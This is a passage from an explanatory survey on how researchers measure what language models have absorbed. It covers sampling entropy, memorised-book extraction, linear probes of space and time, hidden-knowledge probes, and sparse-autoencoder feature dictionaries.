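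The narrowing also appears at the level of single tokens. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured the entropy of models' next-token predictions, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on a few tokens. The post-trained Llama 3.1 70B had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies, which is nearly the same as having only one possible next token, and 1.74 nats on web text, which is equivalent to choosing evenly between five or six tokens. This comparison changes the kind of text as well as the situation, but five post-trained models also had lower entropy in the assistant's turns than in the user's turns of the same conversations.

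So the loss of variety is strongest when a model writes as the Assistant, the character that post-training favours on the simulator view. That may be why removing the chat template brought back some variety in the metaphors about time. Removing the template would not turn a post-trained model back into a base model, because the weights stay the same.

### What the frequencies in a sample estimate

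The share of texts about a topic is an estimate of a precise quantity. Let q(s) be the probability of choosing the opening s, and let P(x | s) be the probability that the model, with its current weights θ and sampling settings σ, continues it with the text x. As the number of samples grows, the share of texts that the labeller assigns to topic c approaches

$$f(c)=\sum_{s} q(s)\sum_{x:\ \text{label}(x)=c} P_{\theta,\sigma}(x\mid s)$$

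The corpus affects the result of this formula only through the weights, which post-training has also altered. The researcher controls the openings, the settings and the labels. Top-p sampling discards unlikely tokens at every step, so it can exclude a text that needs one unusual word. Even without this cutoff, a base model's output would match the mix of its corpus only if the model predicted that corpus perfectly and started where documents start.

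The topics a model writes about freely could differ greatly from those in its training corpus. Computer code and mathematical web pages make up about 9.5% of the tokens in Olmo 3's main training mix, but GPT-OSS wrote about programming or mathematics in 51.7% of its texts. This comparison is rough, because the models are different and one figure counts tokens while the other counts texts. The samples alone are not enough to tell whether GPT-OSS's share comes from an unusual corpus, from post-training on such problems or from the wording of the openings.

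Sample size limits what this method can find. With 16,000 texts, a topic that makes up 1% of a model's output should measure between about 0.85% and 1.15% in most experiments. But if a model mentioned the Space Needle in one text out of 100,000, a sample of that size would have a 15% chance of including it. Free sampling is therefore good for finding a model's common habits, but not the many facts it rarely mentions.

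### Exploring continuations as a tree

A researcher can collect many continuations of the same text. *Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) describes Loom, an interface for doing this with GPT-3. Loom generates several continuations and shows them as branches of a tree. The user reads them, picks one to extend, and can return to any earlier point to try another. If the passage ends with "The tower that Seattle built for the fair was called", the branches show different names the model might give, including wrong ones that would not appear in a single answer. Loom can also place branches where continuations are likely to diverge, instead of at regular intervals.

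Other developers have adapted the idea. *Loom plugin for Obsidian* describes a version for a note-taking program, intended for experiments with base models. *generAItor*, by Spinner, Kehlbeck and colleagues, uses a tree to display the candidate outputs that a text-generation algorithm considers, most of which users normally never see. *Beyond One Output* (2026) presents GROVE, which replaces the tree with a graph. Outputs often diverge and later return to the same wording, and a graph can merge them at that point, while a tree would keep them separate. GROVE's developers ran three controlled user studies, which evaluated the tool rather than what any model has absorbed.

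Users of Loom mainly report that it gives them a feel for how a model behaves. According to *preface to simulacra and simulation selections from the work*, Loom's developer, the blogger Janus, spent hundreds of hours with GPT-3 and arrived at the simulator view partly through this experience. Such exploration can turn up things nobody would have thought to ask about and suggest ideas to test.

The reports are weak evidence about a model, though. Reynolds and McDonell drew their early insights from developing and testing their own tool, and someone who knew Janus personally wrote the preface as a pitch to new readers. The selection of branches is a bigger problem. The preface describes how Janus steered base models towards dreamlike, incoherent stories and then worked that incoherence into the plot. With five branches at each of ten steps, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible paths.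 A user who picks the most interesting branch each time ends up with a text that random choices would rarely produce. This shows that the model can produce such a text with help, but not that it tends to.

Users could partly address this problem by publishing the branches they rejected, since Loom can save whole trees. Other researchers could then count how often a theme appeared before anyone selected it, although the choice of starting text would still affect the count.

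### Recovering passages word for word

Researchers can also use sampling to test whether a model can reproduce a particular text. They have to supply the text, which reintroduces availability bias, but the measurement is much more exact. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) ran this test on 200 books and 14 models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*.

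They take a passage z, give the model its first a tokens and calculate the probability that it continues with exactly the next j:

$$p_z=\prod_{t=a+1}^{a+j}P(z_t\mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1})$$

In the main experiments, a and j were both 50, the temperature was 1, and the model could choose only among the 40 most likely tokens at each step. The software reads all the probabilities in a single pass, without generating any text. For a quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, one of the first Llama models had a p_z of about 35%, so it would reproduce the exact words roughly once in three attempts.

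Long passages normally have tiny probabilities. Even if every token has a probability of 90%, a 50-token passage has a probability of only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if p_z was at least 0.1%, or one attempt in a thousand. To reach that threshold, the 50 tokens need an average probability of about 87%.

A model is less likely to write a passage unprompted than to continue it from its first 50 tokens, because it must also produce those 50 tokens. A page that a model could continue almost perfectly might therefore never appear in 256,000 free samples.

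To cover a whole book, the researchers started a new passage every ten characters, about 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They then calculated the share of the book's characters that fell within at least one extracted continuation. These are the results for two novels at stricter thresholds:

| Model tested by Cooper and colleagues | Novel | Share with p_z of at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
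|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1, 65 billion parameters | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1, 65 billion parameters | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
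| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

All three models had both novels in their training data, as part of a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books called Books3. Across random passages from the collection, the Llama 3.1 model had memorised only about 0.6%, but it had memorised a few books almost completely, including *1984*. Most of the 200 books showed little or no memorisation in most models. The researchers picked half of the books deliberately, including many popular ones, so the results cannot be extrapolated to the whole collection.

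Models of similar size memorised different amounts of the same book. Passages extracted from the Llama 3.1 model covered 49.1% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 3.9% for DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model and 5.8% for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Among Llama models of similar size, newer versions usually memorised more of a given book. Popular books are also copied and quoted widely online, so appearing once in Books3 probably doesn't fully explain why models memorised them.

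Two controls support the method. Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, could reproduce only widely copied quotations from a test book, such as verses from the King James Bible. The researchers also tested Llama models on four books published after the models' training ended. For one of these books, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no continuation had a probability above one in a quadrillion.

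Cooper and colleagues also had the Llama 3.1 model write out *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D". They used beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once and keeps the most probable. Their program fed the model's output back in as the next prompt and supplied a new chapter heading whenever the model would otherwise have ended the text. The result had a similarity of 0.992 to the 304-page book, where 1 is a perfect match. Researchers have also shown that some commercial systems can reproduce training text.

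Prompt length also affects the measurement. With 50-token openings, passages extracted from the Llama 3.1 model covered about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, but with 800-token openings they covered nearly 80%. Other books remained mostly unextractable even with long openings. A low figure from short prompts therefore does not show how much of a book the weights retain.

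## Probing activations for information named in advance

A model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, can contain information that never appears in its output. For example, the activations for the words "Space Needle" may indicate Seattle even if the text that follows never mentions the city. Researchers with access to a model's weights can test for this with a linear probe, a simple formula they train to read one chosen property from the activations.

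### How to build a linear probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations contain the locations of places. The work has four steps:

1. Collect several thousand place names with their latitudes and longitudes.
2. Run each name through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token of the name. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 gives 4,096 numbers per name.
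3. Set some of the places aside and use the rest to find a formula that turns activations into coordinates.
4. Apply the formula to the places set aside and compare its predictions with the true coordinates.

For the third step, let A be a table with one row of activations per place, and Y a table of the true coordinates. A standard method called ridge regression chooses the coefficients W that minimise the squared errors plus a penalty:

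$$W = \arg\min_{W}\ \|Y-AW\|^2+\lambda\|W\|^2 = (A^\top A+\lambda I)^{-1}A^\top Y$$

The penalty, with strength λ, discourages large coefficients that would fit the quirks of individual places. For a new place with activations a, the predicted coordinates are aW, so each coordinate is a weighted sum of the 4,096 activations. The model's own weights do not change.

The usual score for the fourth step compares the probe's errors with those from always guessing the average value ȳ:

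$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than the average scores 0. A worse one has a negative score.

### Places and dates in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used this procedure on six lists of names, titles and headlines. Their probes could read both locations and dates from Llama 2, a leading open model at the time:

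| What the probe predicted | Items in the list | R², 7 billion parameters | R², 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Location of places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Location of places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
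| Publication date of news headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

Scores were lowest on the New York list, probably because it consists largely of obscure schools, bridges and housing projects. More flexible probes, small neural networks with 256 neurons, scored only slightly higher on some lists and lower on others. A weighted sum therefore captures nearly all the information these probes could find.

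Accuracy rose through the first half of the model's layers and then levelled off. Putting a request for the coordinates before the name made almost no difference, which suggests that the model computes a rough location whether or not the text calls for one. Putting ten random tokens before the name did reduce accuracy.

### A map or a list of countries

A probe could score well even if the model had nothing like a map. As Gurnee and Tegmark point out, the activations might indicate only which country a place is in. The probe could then learn from the labels where each country lies and put every French town in the middle of France.

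To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out at a time. They scored each prediction by the share of places whose predicted locations were closer to the place's true location than its own predicted location was. Random guesses would score 0.5. For the largest model, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the place's country was missing from the probe's training data. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to other countries but in the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a map, because the activations could also indicate larger regions. Leaving out a whole century affected date predictions less, raising the error for historical figures from 0.115 to 0.119.

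Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, compared the same lists with a much simpler source of information, static word embeddings. A static word embedding is a fixed list of numbers for a word, calculated from the words that appear near it in a corpus, without any processing of the name as a whole. Barenholtz averaged the embeddings of the words in each name and trained the same kind of probe on the result. He also used entity embeddings, which have one list of numbers per Wikipedia article, so Munich the city and *Munich* the film have separate lists.

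| What Barenholtz's probe read | R² for latitude and longitude | Median error in location | R² for year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average word embedding (GloVe) | 0.48 and 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Entity embedding (Wikipedia2Vec) | 0.79 and 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 and 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 and 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

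Word associations alone therefore account for much of what the probes recovered. The entity embeddings had an advantage because they started with the correct identity of each place and came from Wikipedia, the source of the lists. Llama 2's predictions were still much more precise, but most of their lead in R² came from putting places in the right country. Guessing the average latitude of each place's true country would give an R² of 0.96, higher than Llama 2's. Within countries, the correlation between Llama 2's predictions and the true latitudes was only 0.35.

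Barenholtz also left out whole continents, which is a harder test than leaving out one country, whose neighbours remain in the probes' training data. Every probe then did worse than guessing the average. He concludes that a successful probe cannot show that language models have a map, but not that they lack one.

Llama 2's activations clearly indicate the country of most places on the list, but saying that the model has absorbed their coordinates would suggest more precision than the probes found.

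Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why coordinates can emerge from word associations. They assume that the probability of two place names i and j appearing near each other depends on how common each name is and on the distance between the places:

$$P_{ij} = P_i\,P_j\,C(\text{distance between } i \text{ and } j)$$

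Word embeddings in effect compress a table of how often words occur together by keeping its strongest patterns. Karkada and colleagues prove that when the table depends only on the distance between the places or times the words name, these patterns are sines and cosines of position. For month t, the two strongest components are proportional to cos(2πt/12) and sin(2πt/12), which arranges the twelve months in a circle. Years and places don't wrap around, but their embeddings also vary in waves. A linear probe can add these waves to approximate a position, and including shorter waves makes the approximation more precise.

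The researchers found the predicted shapes in large language models as well as in word embeddings. The months still formed a circle when the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months. The frequency of many other words varies with the time of year, so how often they appear with each month is enough to recover the order. A model can thus arrange months or cities correctly without training on any sentence that states the arrangement.

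### Checking what the probe learned by itself

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews several weaknesses of the method. One is that a probe may learn the property from its labelled examples instead of finding it in the model. With enough examples and a flexible enough formula, a probe could learn almost any task from activations that merely identify the input.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this danger with random labels. Their real task was to read a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so a probe has to memorise them. The probe's selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

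$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The neural network's high accuracy on parts of speech is weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network could memorise nearly any labelling. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second.

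Other researchers dispute how much a control task reveals. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the random labels do not resemble language. "Love" can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the probe's best strategy is to memorise each word's label. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), control accuracy fell substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with one whose weights were random. The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, and low selectivity is not necessarily due to the probe. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) nevertheless treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property.

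Random labels would be of little use for the place lists. Each name appears only once, so a probe that memorised random coordinates for some names could not predict the coordinates of others. Testing on held-out names already rules out that kind of memorisation. The remaining doubt concerns groups such as countries, which can be addressed by holding out whole groups.

A model with random weights is another useful comparison. It has learned nothing, so a probe's score on it shows how much of the result doesn't depend on training. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) made this comparison for a model trained on navigation in Manhattan. A linear probe predicted the latitude of street intersections with an R² of 0.988 from the trained model and 0.534 from an untrained copy. More than half of the score was therefore possible without training, presumably because even random weights preserve some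 information about the input.

### Changing the activation and watching the output

Even if the activations really contain a property, the model may not use it. To find out, researchers change the activations and observe the effect on the output. They may fix one neuron at a chosen value, or take the direction v that a probe has found and add a multiple of it to the activations a:

$$a' = a + \alpha v$$

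If v points towards later dates, a positive α should make the model write later dates.

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for individual neurons that line up with their probes. One neuron in the smallest Llama 2 model had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model prompts that named a work and its creator and ended with "was written in 19", then fixed the neuron at different values. This changed the decade the model predicted in all three examples they show (a song, a film and a book).

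Spatial information inside a model can also affect its output. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, altered this information in two smaller models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo, which affected their next-word predictions and their performance on a task that required geography. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how a model represents the positions of objects in a described scene. The researchers found three directions that seemed to correspond to the three dimensions of space and pushed the activations along them. Pushing towards "above" changed the model's answer as intended in all 100 cases.

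An intervention shows whether changing the activations affects the output, which tests with control tasks or missing countries cannot show. It doesn't show how the change affects the output. Pushing the activations towards "above" might move an object in an internal scene, or it might only make the word "above" more likely. A negative result is also ambiguous, because the model could hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

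Each result applies only to the information that the researchers changed. The study of Manhattan navigation found evidence that the model uses a kind of compass pointing towards its goal, but did not show that it uses the map of intersections. Llama 2's date neuron likewise provides no evidence that the model uses latitude.

### How common a relation has to be

A probe for latitude reads one number for each place. Researchers can also look for a relation, such as the one that connects each country to its capital. A relation is linear in a model if one formula of this form works for all its subjects:

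$$\text{object} \approx W \cdot \text{subject} + b$$

Here "subject" and "object" are the activations for, say, France and Paris. The same W and b should also map the activations for Italy to those for Rome.

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo and colleagues, 2025) examines when such a formula appears. The researchers chose models with public training data so they could count how often the subject and object of each fact occurred together in Dolma, the corpus behind OLMo, and in The Pile. They tested each formula with an intervention, using it to change the activations for one subject, for example so that the model would answer Rome for France, and checking whether the model's answer changed accordingly.

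Relations whose subjects and objects appeared together more often were more likely to be linear. Relations consistently became linear once their pairs had occurred together about 1,000 to 4,000 times, depending on the model, and some did so with fewer occurrences. The link held throughout training, so it did not just reflect the model becoming more capable. It is still only a correlation, and common relations may differ from rare ones in other ways, such as how consistently people phrase them.

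These thresholds are far higher than the number of repetitions needed for a model to retain a text. *Hubble*'s largest model, trained on 500 billion tokens, showed clear signs of memorising planted passages after 64 copies. A model may therefore have stored many facts about a relation even though no single formula can recover them, so a search for linear relations is likely to miss much of the long tail.

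Merullo and colleagues also trained a second program to estimate how often a term had occurred in the corpus from how well the linear formulas worked. It gave useful estimates even for a model trained on a different corpus, though some were far off. This method could estimate how often undisclosed data mentions the Space Needle, whereas a tokenizer can reveal the rough mix of languages and code. The method requires access to the weights, so it suits models such as Llama, whose developer publishes the weights but not the corpus.

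### Answers a model ranks first but does not give

Gekhman and colleagues used a probe to look for facts that models retain but fail to state. Their score K, the share of answer pairs in which the correct answer ranks above the wrong one, depends on the method that ranks the answers. External methods may use only the probabilities a model gives to tokens, while internal methods may also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of n facts if some internal method T beats every external method S by a margin Δ large enough to rule out chance:

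$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K_i(T)\ >\ \max_{S}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K_i(S)+\Delta$$

Gekhman and colleagues tested three external methods, since nobody can test them all. The first used the probability of generating the answer, and the second adjusted that probability for the answer's length. For the third, they showed the model a proposed answer, asked whether it was correct, and measured the probability of the word "True".

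Their internal method was a linear probe that read the activations for a question together with a proposed answer and estimated whether the answer was correct. They trained it on one right and one wrong answer to each of about 2,000 other questions, most of which the model could answer. The following scores are for the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

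| Proposed answer | Correct? | Probability that Gemma generates it | Probability of "True" | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The generation probability ranks three of them correctly, the "True" method five, and the probe all eight. Gemma would answer "BMW" about three times in four, although its activations contain enough information to rank both correct answers above the wrong ones.

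The probe outperformed all three external methods in each of twelve tests, which covered three models and four kinds of fact. The "True" method was always the best external method, and its success largely explains why the probe's lead was only 14% for Llama, compared with 40% on average. Llama could often confirm an answer that it was unlikely to generate, so much of what it failed to produce was still accessible through a different question.

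Hidden knowledge was hard to turn into better answers. Taking each model's most likely token at every step gave 21.2% correct answers on average. Sampling 1,000 answers and choosing the one the probe scored highest raised this to 23.7%. When the researchers added the correct answer to the samples wherever the model had not produced it, the highest-scoring answer was correct 32.0% of the time. The probe therefore gave its highest score to many correct answers that sampling had not found.

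The probe always receives a proposed answer, so it measures recognition, as a multiple-choice question does. Gekhman and colleagues argue that ranking many plausible answers to one question is better evidence that a model encodes a specific fact than sorting unrelated statements into true and false. For example, a model can encode that BMW did not make a particular bus without encoding which company did.

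### Missing facts and failed recall

Generating and checking so many answers takes a lot of computation, so Gekhman and colleagues studied only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Outsiders cannot probe GPT-5 or Gemini because the companies do not release the weights. For those models, researchers have to change the prompt to test whether a model lacks a fact or fails to recall it.

Calderon and colleagues found that the balance between missing facts and failed recall depends on model size. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters failed to encode 85% of the study's Wikipedia facts, so most of its errors came from missing facts. The 27-billion-parameter version failed to encode only 23%, and failed recall caused a larger share of its errors. Failed recall accounted for more than 70% of the errors in GPT-5.2 and an even larger share in the strongest models.

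Letting a model reason before it answers helps most where recall is weakest. Gemini 3 Pro's recall of obscure facts improved by 20.1 percentage points, compared with 11.3 for popular ones. GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions shrank from nine points to two. Reasoning recovered only 5–20% of the facts that models had failed to encode, well below the rate for encoded facts, which suggests that it mainly helps models recall facts they have already stored. The strongest models still failed to recall 11–12% of the facts after reasoning.

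A test that accepts only exact matches can make a badly formatted answer look like lost knowledge. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examines 300 trivia questions that a base model answered correctly but a fine-tuned version got wrong under strict word matching. In 77.3% of cases, the fine-tuned model's answer was too long or in the wrong form. After being shown four solved examples, it recovered 90% of the answers.

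*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) proposes a test that needs no activations. The researchers give the model only the first token of the correct answer and let it complete the rest. For comparison, they give it the first token of a wrong answer that is of the same type and about equally probable under the model. If the model completes the correct answer, the rest must come from what it has retained or can infer.

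For facts in Wikipedia, then, frontier models more often fail to recall a fact they have stored than fail to store it. Nobody has shown the same for much rarer facts. Even the best models missed most of Li's hardest questions, and nobody has established, using probes or prompts that resemble the training text, how many of those answers the models have stored.

### Only what somebody thought to label

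To train a probe, a researcher chooses a property and collects labelled examples. The activations for "Fenway Park", one of the names in Gurnee and Tegmark's lists, may also indicate baseball, Boston's team and the year the stadium opened, but a location probe would not reveal these. A researcher would have to think of each property, collect labels and train another probe, so availability bias affects probes as much as lists of questions. The correctness probe covers more kinds of fact, but a researcher still has to write the question and find candidate answers. For example, Gemma never produced the answer "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, so the researchers had to add it themselves.

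Labels also make it hard to see a model's own mistakes. If a model consistently treated a Spanish town as Portuguese, a probe trained on true coordinates might put the town in Portugal. The researcher would record an error but could not tell whether it came from the model or the probe.

The name a researcher gives a direction may not fit either. In a 2026 study discussed by Barenholtz, Tagliabue and colleagues looked for a direction representing pain in 25 models, and found one by comparing sentences about pain with other sentences. In a later version, its similarity to a direction for negative emotion rose from 0.21 to 0.77 when they changed the comparison sentences. Whether the direction represents pain in particular or distress in general therefore depends partly on the examples they chose. Sparse autoencoders find directions without labelled examples, but researchers then have to work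 out what each one represents.

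## Inventories of features and tools for browsing them

A researcher who trains a probe has to guess how the model divides up its subject, and the guess can be wrong. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes one such case involving Othello-GPT, a small model of the board game Othello. Researchers first assumed that its activations recorded whether each piece was black or white, but the activations instead recorded whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. A sparse autoencoder does not require this kind of guess, because it compiles its list of directions from unlabelled text.

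### Rebuilding activations from a dictionary

The method assumes that a model represents each concept as a direction in the space of its activations. It also assumes superposition, which means that a layer represents far more concepts than it has dimensions. A space with a few thousand dimensions can hold only a few thousand directions that are exactly perpendicular to one another, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, the concepts interfere slightly, which does little harm if only a few are relevant at a time.

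The autoencoder is a second, simpler network. Its encoder turns the activations x into a long list of feature strengths, most of which are zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction dᵢ and adds up the results:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i,\qquad f_i(x)=\max(0,\ w_i\cdot x + c_i)$$

Training adjusts the directions dᵢ, along with wᵢ, cᵢ and b, to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|\right]$$

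The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises activating many features or activating them strongly. The finished set of directions is called the dictionary. For the last token of "Space Needle", a good dictionary might rebuild most of the activations from a feature for towers, one for Seattle and a few dozen others.

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models at the time. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the rebuilt activations captured at least 65% of the variance in the originals. Up to 35% of the variance could therefore be missing from the inventory, and the dictionary does not show what that part contains.

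Some of the error comes from the objective. Penalising the strength of active features pushes the autoencoder to make them all weaker than they should be, a problem known as shrinkage. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes newer dictionaries that Google DeepMind has released for its Gemma 3 models. The penalty used to train these dictionaries depends on the number of active features instead of their strength. Each dictionary has a target, such as 10 or 100 active features per token, and the penalty grows with the square of the distance from that target.

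### Naming a feature from the texts that activate it

The autoencoder gives each feature a number and a direction but no name. To name a feature, researchers run a large amount of text through the model and read the passages where the feature is strongest. Almost all of the strongest passages for feature 31,164,353 of the largest Sonnet dictionary mention the Golden Gate Bridge. Millions of features are too many to label by hand, so a language model drafts the labels. Researchers can test a draft label by having a model use it to predict how active the feature will be on other passages. These predictions were significantly better for 100 randomly chosen features than for 100 randomly chosen neurons.

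The passages that activate a feature most strongly may fit more than one label. One feature was active on a Python variable misspelled as "rihgt", so it might have stood for typing errors in general. Templeton and colleagues found that it was inactive on the same misspelling in English prose but active on bugs in two other programming languages and on division by zero, and concluded that it stood for errors in code. When they set the feature to a high value, Sonnet reported an error in a correct program. When they set it to a strongly negative value, Sonnet gave the output that a buggy program would have produced without the bug.

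*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming features after their strongest examples. Most of the text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues also found that the feature responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks and to similar bridges. They reply that the strongest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour, and that rounding weak ones down to zero makes features more specific with little loss of accuracy. This is a good answer for someone who wants to steer the model, but the label alone would still mislead someone reading a catalogue of features, because the feature responds to a much wider range of text than the label suggests.

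It is harder to check the converse, that a feature is active every time its concept comes up, because researchers need an unbiased collection of texts about the concept. As a basic test, Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The bridge feature had the highest average activity of any feature in every language.

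### How features are arranged

Features whose directions are similar tend to have related meanings. The closest neighbours of the bridge feature include Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco. Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and tourist attractions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, are further still. Around an immunology feature, Templeton and colleagues found separate clusters for weakened immune systems, particular diseases and laboratory techniques. A more distant cluster concerned legal immunity.

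Larger dictionaries divide these neighbourhoods more finely, which researchers call feature splitting. One San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The larger dictionaries also have a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the same part of the smallest one. The number of features in a dictionary therefore reflects how finely the researcher chose to divide the model's concepts, not how many concepts the model has.

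In 2024, Yuxiao Li, Eric Michaud and colleagues studied how features are arranged across whole dictionaries. Features active in the same documents tended to have similar directions. Those for mathematics and code formed their own region, which the researchers compared to a lobe of the brain. Such regions could help organise millions of entries by subject without predefined categories. But closeness doesn't show how two concepts are related. Karkada and colleagues proved that patterns of words occurring together can by themselves produce orderly arrangements, so Alcatraz and the bridge may be neighbours only because the same texts mention both.

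### How common a concept has to be

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many areas. Yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary. To test for a concept, they gave Sonnet the concept's name and took the five most active features. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of each feature, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept.

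To find out why some concepts were missing, the researchers repeated the test on chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 names in each group. They compared the results with how often each name occurred in text similar to the autoencoder's training data. A concept had an even chance of having its own feature at a frequency slightly below

$$\frac{1}{\text{number of live features}}$$

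A feature counts as live if it is active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The rest are dead, and larger dictionaries had more of them:

| Features in the Sonnet dictionary | Share that were dead | Live features | Rarest concept with about an even chance of a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | Named once every 1 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | Once every 2.7 million |
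| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | Once every 12 million |

Suppose the text mentions the borough of Camden once every 2 million tokens and Bexley once every 50 million. Camden would probably have a feature in the middle dictionary but not in the smallest. Bexley would probably be missing from all three, because a dictionary needs roughly 50 million live features to have an even chance of including one for Bexley. If 65% of features were dead, as in the largest dictionary, that would take about 143 million features in total. Some features counted as dead may also represent rare concepts, since a sample of 10 million tokens has about an 82% chance of not mentioning Bexley.

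The activations may still represent a borough that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large non-capital cities and one for places in New York state would together identify New York City. A combination of broader features could identify Bexley in the same way, but searching the dictionary for "Bexley" would not reveal that combination.

The relation shows how far such an inventory is from covering rare concepts. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's main training mix, a concept named once every 12 million tokens comes up nearly 500,000 times. *Hubble*'s largest model memorised passages that appeared only once every 7.8 billion tokens. If the relation holds at that frequency, a dictionary would need billions of live features to cover concepts that rare. Templeton and colleagues expected that finding all of Sonnet's features with their method would take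 much more computing power than training Sonnet did.

### Searching, inspecting and steering

Anthropic has not released Claude's weights, so outsiders mostly study features in open models. Neuronpedia is a public website for studying them. Its *gemma-3-27b* page lets visitors search feature labels, go to a feature by number, browse one layer or open a random feature. Visitors can also use the site's steering tool to strengthen or weaken a feature and see how the model's answers change.

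Someone interested in the Space Needle could search the labels for "Seattle", read the passages behind each result, and then strengthen a promising feature to see whether the model starts mentioning the city. This search is subject to availability bias because it finds only labels that match words the user thought of. The random button avoids this bias. A user who classified 400 randomly drawn features by subject could estimate each subject's share of the dictionary to within about five percentage points, if the labels were accurate.

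Neuronpedia also has a search that runs the model on a given text instead of starting from a label, but its *gemma-3-1b* page listed this option as not enabled. Neuronpedia's interactive demonstration *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) focuses on safety-relevant features in the 27-billion-parameter chat model.

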